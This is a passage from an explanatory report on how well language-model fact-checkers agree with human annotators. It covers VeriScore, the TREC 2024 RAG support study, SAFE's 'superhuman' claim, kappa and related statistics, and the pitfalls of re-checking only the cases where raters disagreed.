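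Suppose 70 of 100 claims are supported, the search misses the evidence for 20 of these, and the program makes no other mistakes. It will correctly label 50 claims "supported" and label the other 50 "unsupported", 20 of them wrongly. People with better evidence would confirm all of the "supported" labels and 60% of the "unsupported" ones, which is close to the pattern in the audit.

Failed retrieval is probably not the main cause in this audit, though. The annotators judged only the search results. If the right page was missing, they would have answered "cannot tell", which confirmed VeriScore's rejection. So in most of the cases they overturned, they must have seen support in the results that the model had missed or rejected as too indirect. Poor retrieval may have contributed by returning snippets that only hinted at the answer. Because the audit counted a rejection as correct when the search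 failed completely, more than 35% of the rejected claims may have support somewhere on the web.

The asymmetry also depends on the evidence. Amatya and colleagues compared the program's Wikipedia verdicts with labels the annotators had given some of the same claims using Wikipedia passages. The annotators confirmed 76% of the program's acceptances and 78% of its rejections.

The audit's two annotators agreed with each other on the web evidence only 78% of the time. The comparison leaves out the claims they disagreed on, which were probably the harder ones. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

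### Effects of the evidence source and the judge

Amatya and colleagues asked whether five training methods made a model more factual. They conclude that the choice of evidence and judge affected the results more than the methods did.

With web search as evidence, VeriScore rated 35% of the claims in the original model's biographies as supported. The four retrained versions that still wrote long answers scored between 28% and 34%. When the researchers checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead, scores fell by about 20 points, to 14% for the original model. Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

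The ranking also changed. Two of the retrained versions scored below the original model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia. One of the gains with Wikipedia was statistically significant, so a researcher who had used only Wikipedia could have reported that the training worked.

When gpt-oss-120b, an open model, replaced GPT-4o as the judge of short answers to a set of trick questions, up to a third of the labels changed and the original model's measured accuracy rose from 42% to 47%. Three of the training methods had changed accuracy by two points or less, and a change of judge could obscure such small differences between models. The other two methods had lowered accuracy by 18 and 25 points, and these drops remained with either judge.

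### Newer models as raters

Most of these raters date from 2023 to 2025. Comparisons from 2026 use newer models but usually give the rater the evidence, so they don't test whether it can find the evidence itself.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, gave three models the transcripts and descriptions of YouTube videos and asked whether the videos supported the claims that cited them. Two people labelled separate samples of about 100 claims. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90% of claims and with the other on 95%. The corresponding figures were 82% and 94% for GPT-5.2, and 80% and 90% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2 was the strictest model. Its agreement with the two annotators differed by 12 points, more than any two models differed on the same sample.

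An agreement rate also depends on how often the human annotators agree with each other. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared gpt-5-nano with two graduate students on 200 claims from the FActScore data. The model agreed with each student about as often as they agreed with each other (76.5% and 77.0% of claims, compared with 73.0%). The students disagreed too often for their labels to show whether the model was accurate.

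Niwa and colleagues tested how much the form of the evidence matters. They took claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and three professional annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The researchers scored models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three labels equally.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama-3.1-Swallow |
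|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| The deciding passage | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| An extract of up to 6,000 characters from the page | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The commercial models lost accuracy when they had to find the deciding passage in a longer extract, but almost no more when they also had to choose among several pages. Llama-3.1-Swallow, a small Japanese model, lost accuracy at both steps, and with ten pages it did hardly better than with no evidence. The researchers made sure the extracts included any passage the annotators had cited, so even this test doesn't cover searches that fail to find the evidence.

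With the longer extract, GPT-5.1 gave the same label as the annotators on 74% of claims and Sonnet 5 on 75%. Some of the remaining mismatches may be errors in the human labels. If one annotator found evidence and the other two chose "not enough information", the reference label followed the one who had found it. This rule reduces the bias toward "not enough information" that missed evidence causes, but it also lets one person's misreading decide the label. Two more people re-labelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But they worked from the passage the original annotators had used, so they could not have noticed evidence that the original annotators had missed.

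Agreement also depends on which labels the raters can choose. For *LLMpedia* (2026), an expert reviewed equal numbers of a model's "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient" verdicts. The expert agreed with between 88% and 94% of the "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts, and agreed least often with the "refuted" ones. Disagreements there were often about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or merely didn't mention it. The expert saw each verdict before deciding whether to agree, which probably raised all of these rates.

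In the legal audit, *GANDR* used four labels, which separated partial support and wrong citations from no support. The two annotators chose the same label for 88.5% of claims. The tool matched them on only 45.8% of those claims, often because it also labelled a claim as lacking full support but for a different reason.

Some recent tests use no independent human labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scores how well current models judge whether cited pages support the claims that cite them, using labels produced by a council of six models. Claude Opus 4.6 was both on the council and among the models scored, so its score partly measures agreement with itself.

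## Measuring agreement between model and human labels

Once a model and a person have labelled the same claims from the same evidence, a researcher can count how often their labels match. This count can mislead, especially when most claims share one label, so researchers usually also report kappa.

### Agreement rate, confusion matrix and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of claims with matching labels. A confusion matrix also shows how the raters disagreed. Its rows are one rater's labels, its columns are the other's, and each cell counts the claims with that combination. This is the matrix for the three claims about Edith Parrow:

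| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 1 | 1 |
| Human: unsupported | 0 | 1 |

The matches lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so the agreement rate is 2/3.

Some matches would occur even if the raters labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the standard definition, which in simpler notation is

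kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the agreement rate and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. We get *C* by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. The human labelled 2/3 of the Parrow claims "supported" and the model 1/3, which gives 2/9. The shares for "unsupported" are 1/3 and 2/3, which gives another 2/9. *C* is therefore 4/9, and kappa is (6/9 − 4/9) / (5/9) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

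The correction matters most when one label dominates. Suppose a human labels 90 of 100 claims "supported", and a second rater labels all 100 "supported" without reading them. They agree on 90% of claims, but *C* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. The table compares the second rater with two others who also agree with the human on 90% of claims.

| Human labels (supported / unsupported) | Second rater | Agreement rate | Kappa |
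|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | always "supported" | 90% | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | differs on 5 claims of each kind | 90% | 0.44 |
| 50 / 50 | differs on 5 claims of each kind | 90% | 0.80 |

The last two raters have the same number of mismatches, but their kappas differ greatly because chance agreement is 82% in one case and 50% in the other. A kappa from a data set of mostly supported claims is therefore not comparable with one from a balanced set.

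When most items get the same label, kappa can be low even if annotators nearly always agree. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave benchmark questions one of two labels. For the Danish questions, pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.25, and its confidence interval included zero. Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, was 0.88.

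James notes that AC1 tends to be more stable than kappa when the labels are uneven. However, it can give an excellent score to a rater who never looks at the evidence, which is a serious drawback for testing model raters. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of "supported" labels. For the careless rater above, *p* is 0.95, so chance agreement is under 10% and AC1 is 0.89. Publishing the confusion matrix is safer because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

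### The TREC 2024 support study

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) includes such matrices for one of the larger comparisons of human and model labels. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In this track, research groups submitted systems that answered questions from Bing's search logs and cited web passages for each sentence. The study covered 45 systems and 36 questions, which TREC calls topics.

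GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and human judges trained by NIST labelled whether a cited passage supported the sentence that cited it. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the researchers could only afford to assess the first. The labels were "full support", "partial support" and "no support". The researchers needed "partial support" because they did not split sentences into claims, so one sentence could contain both supported and unsupported information.

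The judges labelled 6,742 sentence–passage pairs from scratch on 22 topics, and 4,165 pairs on the other 14 topics after seeing GPT-4o's label. GPT-4o labelled every pair from the sentence and passage alone, without giving an explanation.

These are the results for the pairs that people labelled from scratch, as percentages of all 6,742:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
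|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Human: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Human: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

Observed agreement, the sum of the diagonal, is 56.0%. Chance agreement is 0.347 × 0.180 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.408 × 0.461, or 33.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339), or about 0.33.

On a widely used verbal scale for kappa, 0.33 is only "fair", so Thakur and colleagues are generous to call the agreement good, although James notes that researchers do not universally accept the scale's cut-offs. The large number of pairs makes the sampling error small, but they come from only 22 topics, so a different set of questions could change the result more than the sample size suggests.

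GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, assigning the higher label in 30.8% of pairs and the lower one in 13.2%. "Partial support" was one of the two labels in 83% of the disagreements. When GPT-4o assigned it, the human judge assigned "no support" more often (42%) than "partial support" (33%).

The human judges confirmed 76% of GPT-4o's "no support" labels and 66% of its "full support" labels. In the VeriScore audit, by contrast, people confirmed nearly all of the program's acceptances and overturned many of its rejections. The studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but the strictness of the human judges could be part of the explanation.

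### Merging the labels

Most factuality scores need only two labels, and the TREC labels can be reduced to two with a strict or a lenient rule. The strict rule counts a sentence as supported only if the passage supports all of it, while the lenient rule also counts partial support. Agreement under either rule can be calculated from the matrix for the pairs labelled from scratch.

| Labels compared | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
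|---|---|---|---|
| None, partial, full | 56.0% | 33.9% | 0.33 |
| Full support or not | 73.9% | 50.7% | 0.47 |
| Any support or none | 74.7% | 59.8% | 0.37 |

Under the strict rule, the raters agree on the 30.4% of pairs that both labelled "full" and on the 43.5% that neither labelled "full". The agreement rate rises by 18 points with the same labels because a conflict between "none" and "partial" no longer counts as disagreement.

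The lenient rule gives a slightly higher agreement rate than the strict one but a clearly lower kappa. Kappa is lower because both raters found at least some support in most pairs, so under the lenient rule they would often have matched by chance. The choice between the rules should depend on whether a half-supported sentence is acceptable in the text being scored, not on agreement rate or kappa.

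A third option, weighted kappa, keeps all three labels but gives partial credit for near misses. If a conflict between neighbouring labels counts as half a disagreement, kappa for the same pairs is 0.43. When a paper reports "kappa" without specifying the labels and weights, the figure could have been calculated in any of these ways.

### When people see the model's label first

Agreement was much higher on the 14 topics where the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Again, the cells are percentages of all pairs:

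| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: none | 15.9 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Human: partial | 1.8 | 18.7 | 5.4 |
| Human: full | 1.3 | 4.7 | 37.5 |

The labels matched on 72.1% of pairs, with a kappa of about 0.57. The higher agreement does not show that people who see a model's label make better decisions.

Suppose a person working alone labels 80% of claims correctly and a model labels 70% correctly. Each claim has two possible labels, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (56% of claims) or both are wrong (6%), for a total of 62%. If the person copies the model's labels instead, agreement rises to 100% and the person's accuracy falls to 70%.

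Real judges do not copy every label, and a model's label could also help them by prompting them to reread a passage they had skimmed. The matrices are compatible with both copying and rereading. Disagreements between neighbouring labels fell from 36.6% of pairs to 20.4%, but conflicts between "none" and "full" stayed at about 7.5%. So the judges probably deferred to GPT-4o, or were persuaded by its labels, mainly in borderline cases. The labels don't show whether the judges' new answers were better.

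The two conditions also used different topics. If the 14 topics happened to have clearer answers, agreement would have been higher anyway. GPT-4o used its three labels in similar proportions in both sets, which makes a large difference in the material less likely but doesn't rule it out. Isolating the effect of seeing the label would have required human judgments of the same pairs with and without it.

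Until someone does that, the 56% is the better estimate of how far the judges and GPT-4o agreed independently. *Gold vs. Translation* bases its agreement figures on the original labels, before a review assisted by GPT-5.2. This is a sensible precaution for projects that use a model to help review human labels.

### Rankings agreed better than labels

TREC's main purpose is to compare systems, so Thakur and colleagues also tested whether the two sets of labels gave the same ranking of systems. They scored full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the average of these scores over the sentences that cite a passage, while weighted recall is the average over all sentences, with zero for any sentence that cites nothing.

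The two rankings of the systems were compared with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Items ranked | Measure | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole systems | weighted precision | 0.884 | 0.792 |
| Whole systems | weighted recall | 0.892 | 0.822 |
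| Single answers | weighted precision | 0.470 | 0.611 |
| Single answers | weighted recall | 0.539 | 0.671 |

A tau of 0.884 means the raters put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order, although they gave the same label to only 56% of sentences. A system's score averages many labels, so some errors cancel. GPT-4o's leniency also had little effect on the ranking, because it raised most systems' scores together. Its average score for a cited sentence was 0.64, compared with 0.53 from the human judges.

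The rankings matched much less well for single answers, which contain only a few sentences each. GPT-4o's labels were therefore reasonable for ranking these 45 systems but poor for judging which of two answers was better supported.

The recall figures may slightly overstate agreement. A sentence without a citation automatically scores zero, so the human and model scores match on it without anyone making a judgment.

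When annotators saw GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with it more often on single labels. But tau between the human and model rankings of whole systems was lower, probably because each system's average came from 14 topics instead of 22 and was therefore noisier.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the same study, lists each system's scores. Those scores reproduce the tau of 0.884 for weighted precision only if one system, *webis-manual*, is left out. This system ranks 19th by GPT-4o's labels and last by the human labels. Its answers average 14 sentences in the GPT-4o data and fewer than two in the human data, so the human labels apparently cover only a small part of its answers.

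Omitting the system is reasonable if its two scores come from different sentences. Including it would lower tau to about 0.84. Because one missing batch of labels can change tau this much, it is worth checking that both raters labelled the same items before calculating agreement.

The remaining 44 systems form 946 pairs, and GPT-4o and the human judges ranked 55 of them in opposite order. Most of these reversals involved systems with similar scores. For example, both had the same four systems at the top, but GPT-4o's second-ranked system was fourth in the human ranking.

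Tau also ignores how large the scores are. If a model added 0.1 to every system's score, tau would still be 1 even though every published score was wrong. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about ordinary correlation, using a hypothetical model that scores answers 0.3 points too low. The model's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores, but a kappa of only 0.45.

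Later TREC evaluations produced broadly similar results with newer models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares gpt-oss-120b with NIST judges on the same three levels of support. The model and the judges ranked whole systems similarly, but scores on single topics varied more. Another 2025 track tested systems that help readers assess whether news is trustworthy. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau of 0.872 between model and human rankings when the systems wrote reports, but only 0.678 when they wrote questions for readers to ask. Close agreement on one task therefore does not guarantee close agreement on another, even when the judging method is similar.

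### Re-judging the disagreements

To find out which rater was right more often, Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had an independent human judge label them from scratch.

| Independent judge's label | Topics labelled from scratch | Topics where judges saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Matched the first human judge | 31% | 37% |
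| Matched neither | 18% | 11% |

The independent judge sided with GPT-4o more often in both conditions. The result in the second column reflects especially poorly on the first judges, because they had seen GPT-4o's label and decided against it.

If the independent judge was always right, these figures give a rough minimum error rate for each rater. The raters disagreed on 44% of the pairs labelled from scratch. The first human was wrong in 69% of those disagreements (51% plus 18%), or about 30% of all pairs. GPT-4o was wrong in 49% of them, or about 22% of all pairs. Any mistakes on pairs where the raters agreed would raise both rates. But the judge was one person and made some borderline decisions, so these are not reliable estimates of accuracy.

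A judge's tendency to favor certain labels can also affect the comparison. In the disagreements on the from-scratch topics, GPT-4o used "partial support" about 55% of the time and the first human used it about 29% of the time. A third judge who always answered "partial support" would therefore match GPT-4o in about 55% of these cases and the human in about 29%, a result even more favorable to GPT-4o than the actual one.

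Kappa removes this advantage, since a rater who always gives the same label has a kappa of 0 with everyone. On the from-scratch topics, the independent judge's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the first human. On the other topics, it was 0.27 and 0.07. A shared tendency to choose the same labels therefore doesn't fully explain why the judge agreed more with GPT-4o.

But these kappas are hard to interpret in any other way, because the sample contains only cases where GPT-4o and the first human disagree. Their kappa would be about −0.4 on this sample, compared with 0.33 on the full set. Whenever the independent judge agrees with one of them, the judge must disagree with the other.

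The sample leaves out the 56% of pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human agreed, most of which were probably easier, so the kappa of −0.03 does not mean that two people agree on support no better than chance. If the independent judge had given the same label as they did on 90% of the omitted pairs, the judge would match GPT-4o on about 73% of all pairs and the first human on about 64%, a much smaller gap than the two kappas suggest.

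### A second model is not an independent check

Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, judge the disagreements using the same prompt. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the from-scratch topics and 0.46 on the others. Its kappa with the first human judges was −0.20 and −0.06, respectively.

Llama agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the independent judge did, which counts against reading this as two models and an independent person all finding the first judges wrong. Each model labelled about half of the disagreements "partial support", so a kappa of 0.60 means that they chose the same label about three quarters of the time. The independent judge chose GPT-4o's label only half the time. So in at least a quarter of these cases, the two models must have agreed on a label that the independent judge rejected.

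Some of those rejections may have been the independent judge's mistakes, but it is more likely that the models also shared some errors, such as a tendency to label passages as partial support whenever they were on the right subject. Where both models made the same error, adding Llama's vote to GPT-4o's would make the wrong label look more certain. The simulated crowds of Costabile and colleagues had a similar weakness, although their votes came from copies of one model.

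### What each side got wrong

In the longer account, Thakur and colleagues describe several of GPT-4o's errors. The model sometimes treated related words as equivalent, failing to distinguish police from security specialists. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and labelled the whole sentence fully supported. It also labelled sentences "partial support" when they shared a theme with the passage but the passage did not support them.

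The human judges often missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the human judge chose "no support". GPT-4o correctly chose "full support".

Human judges also accepted sentences that the passage did not support. One claim was that Swift's relationship with Harry Styles started soon after an earlier breakup. The human judge labelled it fully supported, although the cited passage was a general introduction that did not mention Styles. Thakur and colleagues suspect that in such cases the judges relied on what they already knew.

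Some of the corrections are debatable. One sentence in the same answer said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's inexperience. Thakur and colleagues count the human's label of "full support" as correct and GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake, but a strict reader could defend GPT-4o's label because the passage describes only one partner doing this.

### Agreement among people as a yardstick

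An agreement rate of 56% could be poor or as good as anyone could expect, depending on how difficult the labels are to apply. Researchers usually compare it with how often two people agree on the same task. If a model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, replacing one of them with the model should not make the labels noticeably less consistent. The TREC study has no rate of agreement between people for its full set, because the independent judge labelled only disagreements.

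In *Judge's Verdict*, three expert annotators and 54 models graded 1,994 answers by comparing each with a correct answer, which is an easier task than finding support in a passage. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. For each model, Han and colleagues averaged its kappas with the three experts. Most models scored lower than 0.801, but a few scored slightly higher, including Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813 and GPT-4.5 at 0.806.

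A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although some researchers have treated human agreement as a ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, for instance, is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a program's performance. In some of its data sets, the programs came close to the human figure without passing it.

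A rater can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two people each label 90% of claims correctly and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect rater would agree with each of them 90% of the time, 8 points above the human figure, and every remaining disagreement would be a mistake in the human labels.

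*Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* compares a program with three people who assigned diagnosis codes to the same medical documents. It measures agreement with F1, a score that falls when either rater assigns a code that the other doesn't. Against the first annotator on the test data, the program scored 79, and the other two people scored 76 and 67. The program was trained on the majority vote of all three annotators, which removed some of their individual habits.

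In the same data, the first annotator scored 85 against the majority vote, but had helped decide that vote. Including people's own labels in the majority inflates their scores relative to the model's. A fairer test would compare both the model and the person with labels from people who are not being tested.

Low agreement among people limits the score a rater can get. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that if the reference labels are only about 60% certain, the expected accuracy of any rater measured against them is also about 60%, so the test can barely distinguish an expert from a novice. The same paper cites work by Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 of 67% where people reached 57%. Poor labels kept both scores low but did not prevent the models from outscoring people.

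## Re-checking disagreements against the evidence

When a model and a person disagree, someone has to check the disputed claims against the evidence to find out which rater is wrong, as the independent judge did in the TREC study. The most widely reported re-check concerns SAFE, which verifies claims with Google searches. In 2024 its developers reported that it had been right in 76 of 100 disagreements with human annotators, and they called this performance "superhuman". Whether that description is accurate depends a good deal on how the comparison was set up.

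### Setting up a re-check

A researcher who can't re-check every claim on which a human and a model disagree should re-check a random sample. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance*, re-checked the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries in one data set. Those 100 can stand in for the rest only if the order of the file is unrelated to how hard the summaries are to judge.

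Disagreements go in two directions, and a rater may be right much more often in one than in the other. Suppose the model rejected 150 claims that the human accepted, and accepted 50 that the human rejected. An adjudicator checks 50 of each kind and finds the model right in 30 of its rejections and 40 of its acceptances. The model was right in 70 of the 100 cases checked, but its rejections make up half of that sample and three quarters of all the disagreements. Weighting each kind by how often it occurs gives an estimate that the model was right in (0.6 × 150 + 0.8 × 50) / 200, or 65%, of the disagreements.

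The adjudicator should see the claim, the evidence and the labelling rules, but not who gave which label. The TREC judges matched GPT-4o much more often when they could see its label, and a written explanation probably has more influence than a bare label. Explanations can also help by directing a reader to a sentence in the middle of a long passage. One compromise is to have the adjudicator record a decision before reading both raters' arguments and another afterwards.

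The adjudicator has to judge from the same evidence as the raters, or will count correct labels as mistakes. If the two raters had different evidence, the adjudicator should give a separate decision for each source.

The adjudicator also needs options besides "the human was right" and "the model was right", because both raters can be wrong when there are three or more labels. For example, one might label the Parrow marriage "supported" and the other "refuted", when the right label based on the passage is "not enough evidence". Ambiguous claims need a "cannot be decided" option. Without it, the adjudicator has to guess, and the guesses will favour whichever rater shares the adjudicator's habits.

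For every decision, the adjudicator should copy out the sentence that settled it, so that a second person can check the decision in a few seconds.

Finally, the sample should include some claims on which the raters agreed, mixed in with the others and unmarked. These controls keep the adjudicator from assuming that every claim is tricky. They are also the only way to find mistakes that both raters made.

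### SAFE and the human labels

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAFE's labels with the human labels that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore. According to VentureBeat, the two sets of labels matched for 72% of roughly 16,000 claims, and SAFE was right in 76% of a sample of 100 disagreements. DailyAI reports that SAFE used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not a leading model even in 2024, so these figures can't be used to judge current raters.

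SAFE and the human annotators disagreed on 28% of the claims, or about 4,500. Based on a random sample of 100 of these disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for SAFE's share of correct labels is about 67% to 83%. This is well above 50%, so if the sampling and the re-check were sound, SAFE was right in most of the disagreements.

SAFE's accuracy on all 16,000 claims is harder to estimate because nobody re-checked the 72% on which it agreed with the human annotators. If all the agreed labels are right, SAFE was right on that 72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%, or about 93% of all claims. The human labels were right on the same 72% plus at most 24% of the remaining 28%, or about 79%. The human figure is a maximum because annotators could choose from three labels ("supported", "unsupported" and "irrelevant"), so both they and SAFE may have been wrong on some of the claims where they disagreed.

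If 5% of the agreed labels are wrong, both figures drop by 3.6 points (5% of 72%). Nobody has measured this error rate, so the rows below are assumptions.

| Agreed labels that are wrong | SAFE's accuracy | Human accuracy, at most | Human errors per SAFE error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.3% | 78.7% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 89.7% | 75.1% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 2.0 |

SAFE's lead is at least 14.6 points in every row, because a mistake both raters make lowers both figures equally. The disagreements alone are enough to estimate this lead, but not either rater's accuracy or the ratio of their errors. Sampling error adds uncertainty. In the top row, the interval for the 76 cases puts SAFE's accuracy between about 91% and 95%.

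### Was the rating "superhuman"?

Gary Marcus, a researcher known for criticising inflated claims about AI, objected to the word "superhuman" soon after the paper appeared. In a post that ForkLog reproduces, he wrote that he could not tell much about the human subjects from a quick read. The word seemed to him to mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a real fact-checker. He compared this to applying it to the chess software of 1985, which could beat many players but not the best ones.

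VentureBeat agreed with him that SAFE needed a comparison with expert fact-checkers, and asked for details of the annotators' qualifications, pay and methods. Min and colleagues had published many of these details in 2023. Given the pay and the qualification test they described, it is somewhat unfair to call their freelancers underpaid crowd workers.

His main point still holds. Most claims had only one freelancer's label, based on Wikipedia alone. A professional fact-checker would look beyond Wikipedia and could ask a colleague to review the result. Beating these labels does not show that SAFE would beat a fact-checker, let alone the best one.

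The comparison is still useful for deciding whether to use SAFE. Researchers who build benchmarks mostly buy labels of this kind, and VentureBeat put SAFE's cost at about a twentieth of the human cost. If SAFE produces better labels than the ones researchers would otherwise buy, they have good reason to use it whether or not it beats an expert, but that doesn't justify calling it superhuman.

The difference in evidence would be a problem even if all the annotators had been experts. If a claim had support on the web but not in Wikipedia, the annotators' correct label was "unsupported" while SAFE's was "supported". If the people who re-checked the 100 disagreements used the web, they would have counted such cases as human errors.

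If 20 of SAFE's 76 wins were of this kind, the human labels would be correct under their own rules in up to 44 of the 100 disagreements, and for up to 84% of all claims instead of 79%. For the human labels to match SAFE, 52 of the 76 wins would have to be such cases.

It is hard to know how many disagreements involved claims that the web supported but Wikipedia did not. When Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, they found support for three. If about 40% of the FActScore claims were labelled unsupported and a tenth of those had support on the web, such cases would make up about 14 of every 100 disagreements, and SAFE would still be clearly ahead. But the sample of 30 was small, and in the 2026 tests by Amatya and colleagues, Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. If the gap was that large here, the mismatch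 in evidence could account for much more of SAFE's lead.

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which the three student annotators could also use the whole web. SAFE matched the students' majority label on 84% of claims. The students were unanimous on 685 of the 786 claims and split two to one on the rest, so pairs of students agreed on about 91% of claims on average. SAFE agreed with the average student on at most about 89%, and it would reach that figure only if as many as possible of its mismatches with the majority fell on claims where the students were split.

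SAFE therefore agreed with the students less often than the students agreed with each other. It can't have been more accurate than they were on these claims unless they were often wrong about the same ones. When people had access to the same web as SAFE, its ratings showed no sign of being superhuman.

### Errors that both raters share

Medical researchers had the same problem when evaluating diagnostic tests. They compared a new test with an older, imperfect one, re-tested only the patients on whom the two disagreed, and corrected the older test's results accordingly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this practice "discrepant resolution", and in 2007 guidance it told test makers not to base accuracy figures on it.

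The FDA illustrates its objection with a hypothetical study of 220 patients. The example works equally well for claims if we replace "has the disease" with "unsupported", the new test with a model rater, and the old test with human labels.

| Model | Human | Claims | Truly unsupported | Truly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsupported | unsupported | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| unsupported | supported | 5 | 5 | 0 |
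| supported | unsupported | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| supported | supported | 171 | 6 | 165 |

A researcher who re-checks only the nine disagreements will find the model right in eight. If the researcher corrects those eight human labels and leaves the other 211 unchanged, the model will appear to have caught 45 of 46 unsupported claims, or 98%. It actually caught 44 of 51, or 86%.

Most of the difference comes from the six unsupported claims in the bottom row, which both raters accepted. Such errors are especially harmful in a factuality benchmark because they leave false statements labeled as true. They are also likely to be common, since people and models both tend to accept claims that sound plausible.

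Re-checking only disagreements also favours the model because a label can change only where the model disputed it. Each change turns a mismatch into a match, so the model's score can rise but never fall. The FDA points out that even replacing the re-check with a coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. If SAFE and the annotators could use only two labels, and a coin toss had settled the 28% of claims on which they differed, SAFE would have been marked right on about half of them. Its apparent accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 86% without anyone looking at the evidence.

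The corrected labels can also penalise later models. If a better model rejects one of the six unsupported claims that both earlier raters accepted, the benchmark counts its answer as an error.

According to the FDA, re-checking the cases on which two tests disagree can show which test is right more often, provided that the method used to settle the disagreements is reliable. To estimate accuracy, researchers also have to re-check at least some of the cases on which the tests agreed.

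### A re-check with the labels visible

Atasoy and colleagues used the design the FDA advises against. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, both from 2025, whether summaries of news articles contained anything the article did not support. In the QAGS-C data set, both models' labels matched the benchmark label for 194 of 235 summaries. The team assumed these labels were right, and two of the researchers re-examined the other 41 summaries.

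Under the revised labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Relabelling the 41 disputed summaries at random would have made each model right on about half of them, for an accuracy of 91.3%. GPT-5 Mini gained less than it would have from random relabelling and Gemini gained more, which is some evidence that Gemini's labels were better.

The two adjudicators saw the benchmark label, both models' labels and reasons, and the exact words each model marked as unsupported. They applied their own definitions of hallucination, which may have differed from the original annotators' rules.

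Across both data sets in the study, the adjudicators usually sided with the verdict that a summary was hallucinated. When one model called a summary hallucinated and the other model and the benchmark disagreed, the adjudicators backed it in 29 of 34 cases. When one model alone called a summary consistent with the article, they backed it in only 1 of 23.

Both models and the original annotators may have overlooked many errors, since it is easier to miss a small error than to imagine one. But the models' comments may also have swayed the adjudicators, since it is hard to dismiss a highlighted phrase that comes with an argument against it. To show which explanation is right, the adjudicators would have had to judge the same summaries without the comments.

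If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a summary, they took a majority vote of five labels: their own two, the benchmark's and the two models'. When the models agreed, their label needed only one adjudicator's vote to win. The models' labels therefore helped decide whether those same labels were correct. The published results don't show how often this happened, but the adjudicators had initially disagreed on about one in eight of the disputed summaries in QAGS-C and one in six in the other data set.

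### A blind re-check with controls

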